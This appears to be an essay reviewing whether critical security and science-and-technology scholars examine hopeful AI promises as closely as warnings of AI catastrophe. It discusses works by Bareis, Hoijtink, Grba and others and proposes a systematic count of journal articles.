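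Patomäki's complaint therefore applies to warnings as much as to promises. A scholar can use the theory to show that a call for a treaty on superintelligence sounds like an emergency appeal, but she needs something else to judge whether the danger justifies the treaty or whether the treaty would make the world safer.

*Transformative securitization* fills part of this gap by comparing how Denmark and Norway responded to COVID-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change. Some responses strengthened the executive and left less room for debate. Others, especially on climate, involved the public and aimed to change society for the sake of future generations. Talk of danger can therefore promote a hoped-for future as well as limit debate. But the process still begins with a danger, so the idea is little help in studying a promise that doesn't depend on one.

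### Security scholars on AI

The British International Studies Association (BISA) held a roundtable on AI and critical security studies in June 2024. BISA's *The nexus of artificial intelligence and critical security studies* (2024) describes international relations scholars as investigating strategic advantage, nuclear deterrence and the acceleration of technological progress, among other subjects. The speakers planned to add AI's social, economic, ethical and gender-related aspects. That agenda could include utopian promises about AI, but we can't tell from a list of topics how closely anyone would examine those promises.

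In *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of essays on AI and war, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) criticise political and corporate leaders for making both "apocalyptic and utopian AI futures" seem natural. They compare talk about AI to religion, with its visions of salvation and doom, and think such talk hides the interests of those who profit from it.

One of the essays, by Marijn Hoijtink, closely examines a promise. Soldiers, politicians and technology companies often call Ukraine a laboratory for new weapons, and the country's digital minister said he wanted to make it "the world's tech R&D lab". Hoijtink traces this enthusiasm partly to Silicon Valley, where people admire those who move fast and accept failure. She objects that armed forces can always point to the lessons of a failed experiment or the potential of the next one, so failure never counts against experimenting.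 Furedi made the same complaint about officials who treated missing evidence as a sign of hidden danger.

Hoijtink also borrows from Cooper's later work on medicine, in which experimenters stop trying to control risk and standardise probabilities, and try instead "to generate entirely unexpected events" that might lead to innovations. Here a security scholar objects to a hope on the grounds that possibility has replaced probability. Engineers do learn from a drone that misses its target, so her criticism is strongest if no number of misses would persuade the army to stop.

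The collection as a whole is less demanding. Describing both futures as myths is even-handed, but it dismisses them together without identifying what evidence would make either more believable. A reader needs separate answers about whether a particular system will save soldiers' lives and whether it might start a war by accident.

*Apocalyptic imaginaries* compares nuclear weapons and military AI, which people describe both as catastrophic and as indispensable to national survival, so the promise it examines is again a military one. It identifies two visions shared by the debates about these weapons, that they are exceptional and that they are controllable. Governments influenced by these visions increasingly manage the risks and try to limit the weapons' spread, and talk less about disarmament or a ban.

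Security scholars have been borrowing the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, which Sheila Jasanoff developed to describe *desirable* futures and which could help them examine both kinds of future. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, list security scholars and others who have studied imaginaries of AI, drones, tanks, cloud computing and space rockets. They also warn that the word has spread faster than agreement about its meaning, and that scholars have given little attention to methods. One author may use "imaginary" for a hope and another for a fear, so the word's popularity doesn't prove that security scholars now examine both.

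### Where promises are a main subject

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), who examine how technology and society shape each other, have written about promises for decades. They include the sociologists who described how a promise turns into an obligation.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examine official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an unstoppable revolution, then called for strong leadership to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these claims are in tension, because an unstoppable revolution would leave leaders little to decide.

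Critical security scholars examine hopes and fears side by side. China's government hoped AI would help with an ageing population and environmental limits. The US Department of Defense warned that failing to adopt AI would reduce American prosperity and weaken alliances. Both the hope and the fear led to advice to move quickly. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that bleak forecasts help leaders justify unpopular decisions, and that optimistic forecasts encourage people to rush ahead and overlook complications.

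This is close to even treatment, with one large omission. Bareis and Katzenbach don't consider how likely a vision is to come true. They follow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead", and study what a vision lets a government do. That is reasonable for a study of political language, but a legislator with a billion dollars to spend also needs to know whether AI will help with an ageing population.

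Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, include the critics in their comparison. They examine a warning by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised communities. For each text, they ask what future it describes, who should have power in that future, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

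Critical security scholars who compared three views of AI's future conclude that all three treat it as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy. The institute that warns of extinction wants governments to be able to halt AI worldwide, and Andreessen wants free markets. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities resist. The finding about DAIR is the most unusual, because people who criticize both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts seldom have their own forecasts compared with them.

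Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only one text per group, which is very little evidence, as they partly concede when they call their study a snapshot. Their charge of determinism is also too broad. The three texts make conditional predictions, like a doctor's warning that a patient will die without surgery, and such a warning isn't fatalistic. It would be more useful to ask how well each author supports the prediction.

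Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to run small trials, record how AI affects people, and revise the rules as results come in. They consider the objection that a catastrophe might leave no second chance, and reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible. They leave open whether that will continue. Their approach favours promises, even though it sounds neutral, because a trial can confirm that a promised cure works but can't confirm a warning of extinction.

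Two other works concentrate on warnings, even though they use ideas from STS. Bareis and colleagues reviewed papers on existential risk. In September 2024, they searched two large academic databases for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and found 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, and at least two people read each of the remaining 81. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

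That is a fair criticism of the papers. But a search for "human extinction" will not find many essays on the end of disease, so we can't tell from the review whether promoters argue any better. Bareis and colleagues also offer a checklist that would work just as well on promises. Its questions include whether an author expects AI's abilities to grow exponentially, takes account of material limits, or stands to gain from the attention. Altman does stand to gain, since his company sells AI.

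Their introduction shows how easily the two kinds of claim can be confused. It says the close ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking", but Andreessen and Vance have publicly attacked that agenda. A scholar who counts the leading promoters of rapid AI development among those warning of extinction will have trouble examining the promises separately.

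Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible ones that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence doesn't establish this. Even if all 81 papers they reviewed argue badly for taking these futures seriously, the futures could still be plausible and deserve priority. Their search also ended almost two years before the incidents of July 2026.

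Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, surveys speculation about both the benefits and the risks of AI in *Insidious Imaginaries*, but concentrates on people who study existential risk and discusses promises in a few shorter passages. He mocks claims that AI will "solve" the economy and criticises Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for the range of problems he expects AI to help with. Grba's stronger point is that AI companies advertise their help with climate change while selling services to the oil and gas industry and declining to disclose how much energy they use.

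Some of his evidence against the warnings is about people associated with them. He discusses a racist email that Bostrom sent as a student in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported the effective altruism movement. Neither is evidence about whether people can keep control of a superintelligence, though both may be reasons to distrust someone's judgement or refuse their money.

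Grba could answer that he is criticising promises too, because he traces the study of existential risk to utopian beliefs about enhanced humans settling the stars. This describes Bostrom's early papers well, but it is less accurate about someone who simply doesn't want her children to die and would be just as worried if nobody ever left Earth.

Another of his objections does apply equally to both sides. He says nobody can reliably predict the benefits or dangers of a superintelligent machine without a precise definition of intelligence or any precedent for such a machine. The results of 2026 have weakened the part about definitions, since mathematicians could check an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without agreeing on what intelligence is. The lack of precedent remains a problem for both kinds of forecast.

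Like security scholars, STS researchers study military fears. In *Fabulously, Textually, Artificially*, Keller compares the Cold War nuclear standoff with today's rivalry over AI and treats apocalyptic scenarios as a way for states to display control over infrastructure that crosses their borders.

### Why the attention might be uneven

The simplest explanation is that security scholars' job is to study threats. Biegon and colleagues recall that the discipline "broadened" after the Cold War to treat more social and political issues as security concerns. People trained this way will probably notice a new virus before a new vaccine. If this explanation is right, they should neglect promises about civilian AI, nuclear power and medicine, but take an interest in promises of better weapons. The essays on military AI fit that pattern.

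This explanation is awkward for critical scholars in particular, because they criticise officials for seeing the world as a collection of threats. If these scholars study only the threats that officials name, they are letting officials choose their subject.

A more charitable explanation is that academics divide the work, with security scholars examining fears and STS researchers examining hopes. This division is reasonable as long as policymakers hear from both groups. But a committee considering limits on AI may hear from a critic of extinction warnings, while another committee approves a subsidy for AI without hearing from anyone who studies promises about technology.

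The division of labour also cannot explain why Grba and Bareis et al. wrote so much about warnings, since they draw on a tradition that specialises in studying promises. Timing may be part of the reason. When the open letters of 2023 appeared, researchers had been writing about technological promises for decades, but warnings of extinction had only just reached parliaments and front pages.

Hobson and Corry note that existential risk researchers have likewise engaged relatively little with sociology or with critical work on security. Critics who get no reply have little chance to learn which of their objections are mistaken.

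Dislike of the people who give the warnings is harder to assess. Grba's use of the email and the fraud case suggests that it plays some part. But critics of this kind also dislike technology billionaires who promise abundance, which should make them hard on promises as well. Researchers could test the effect of dislike by showing scholars the same forecast, attributed to a billionaire for some and to a climate scientist for others, and asking them to rate how well it was argued. If the ratings differed, the scholars would be judging the speaker as well as the argument. Without such a test, security scholars' subject matter explains more of what they have written than their dislikes do.

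### Does the culture lean towards fear or hope?

Uneven attention could still be useful if it corrected an imbalance elsewhere. A scholar who mostly criticises warnings helps if the public and officials already exaggerate the risk of disaster, but makes things worse if they habitually ignore it.

Furedi argues that Western culture tends to focus on the worst case. The sociologist Karen Cerulo argued almost the reverse in *Never Saw It Coming* (2006). She thinks people and institutions picture the best outcomes in detail and leave the worst ones vague, a habit she calls "positive asymmetry". For example, a couple planning a wedding may know what they will serve at the reception but have no idea what would happen to the house if they divorced.

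Cerulo's cases include the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in January 1986 although engineers had warned that the seals on its boosters might fail in the cold. She also discusses a July 2001 memo in which an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flying schools. His superiors did not act on it. She offers the response to the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the repair of computers before 2000 as exceptions, in which people did prepare properly for the worst. Furedi considered the computer repairs a waste.

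Both writers' conclusions may reflect the cases they chose. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which ten are correct, and acts on 100 of them at random. On average, it will respond to 99 false alarms and one real danger, and ignore nine real dangers. A researcher who studies only the warnings it acted on will conclude that it is obsessed with imaginary threats, while one who studies only the disasters will conclude that it almost never listens. Neither could tell from her own cases whether the agency should act on more warnings or fewer.

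Cerulo and Furedi may also be describing different things. Newspapers and politicians can talk constantly about catastrophe while engineers and managers go on assuming that tomorrow will be like today. This seems to be happening with AI. Warnings of extinction are now familiar, yet most of the money has gone into pursuing the promised benefits, and even the AI Security Institute left its test agents connected to the internet. Cerulo's account fits what institutions have done about AI so far better than Furedi's does, so critics who care about institutions have good reason to spend more of their time on promises.

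### What a count would settle

These works show that some critical security scholars examine promises seriously, mostly promises about weapons, borders and markets. They can't show how common that is, because they were picked for their relevance to the question rather than at random. Even in a random sample of twelve works, if nine dealt only with threats, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. With 90 out of 120, the range would narrow to roughly 66% to 82%.

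A proper count could start with every article on the future of AI published between 2023 and 2026 in *Security Dialogue*, *International Political Sociology* and *Critical Studies on Security*. Two people would read each article separately and record whether it examined a feared future, a hoped-for one or both. They would also note which of the six objections the author raised against each future, and whether she asked for evidence that it was likely. An article that mentions utopia once in its introduction should not count as having examined it.

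The readers would then do the same with a journal from STS, such as *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. If promises got much more attention there, that would support the idea of a division of labour. If both groups of scholars concentrated on warnings, that would count against the idea.

The count also needs a baseline, because equal numbers are not always fair. If ministers make four promises about AI for every warning, a journal that gives them equal space still neglects the promises. The readers could find that ratio by sorting the claims in a few hundred government speeches and strategies from the same years.
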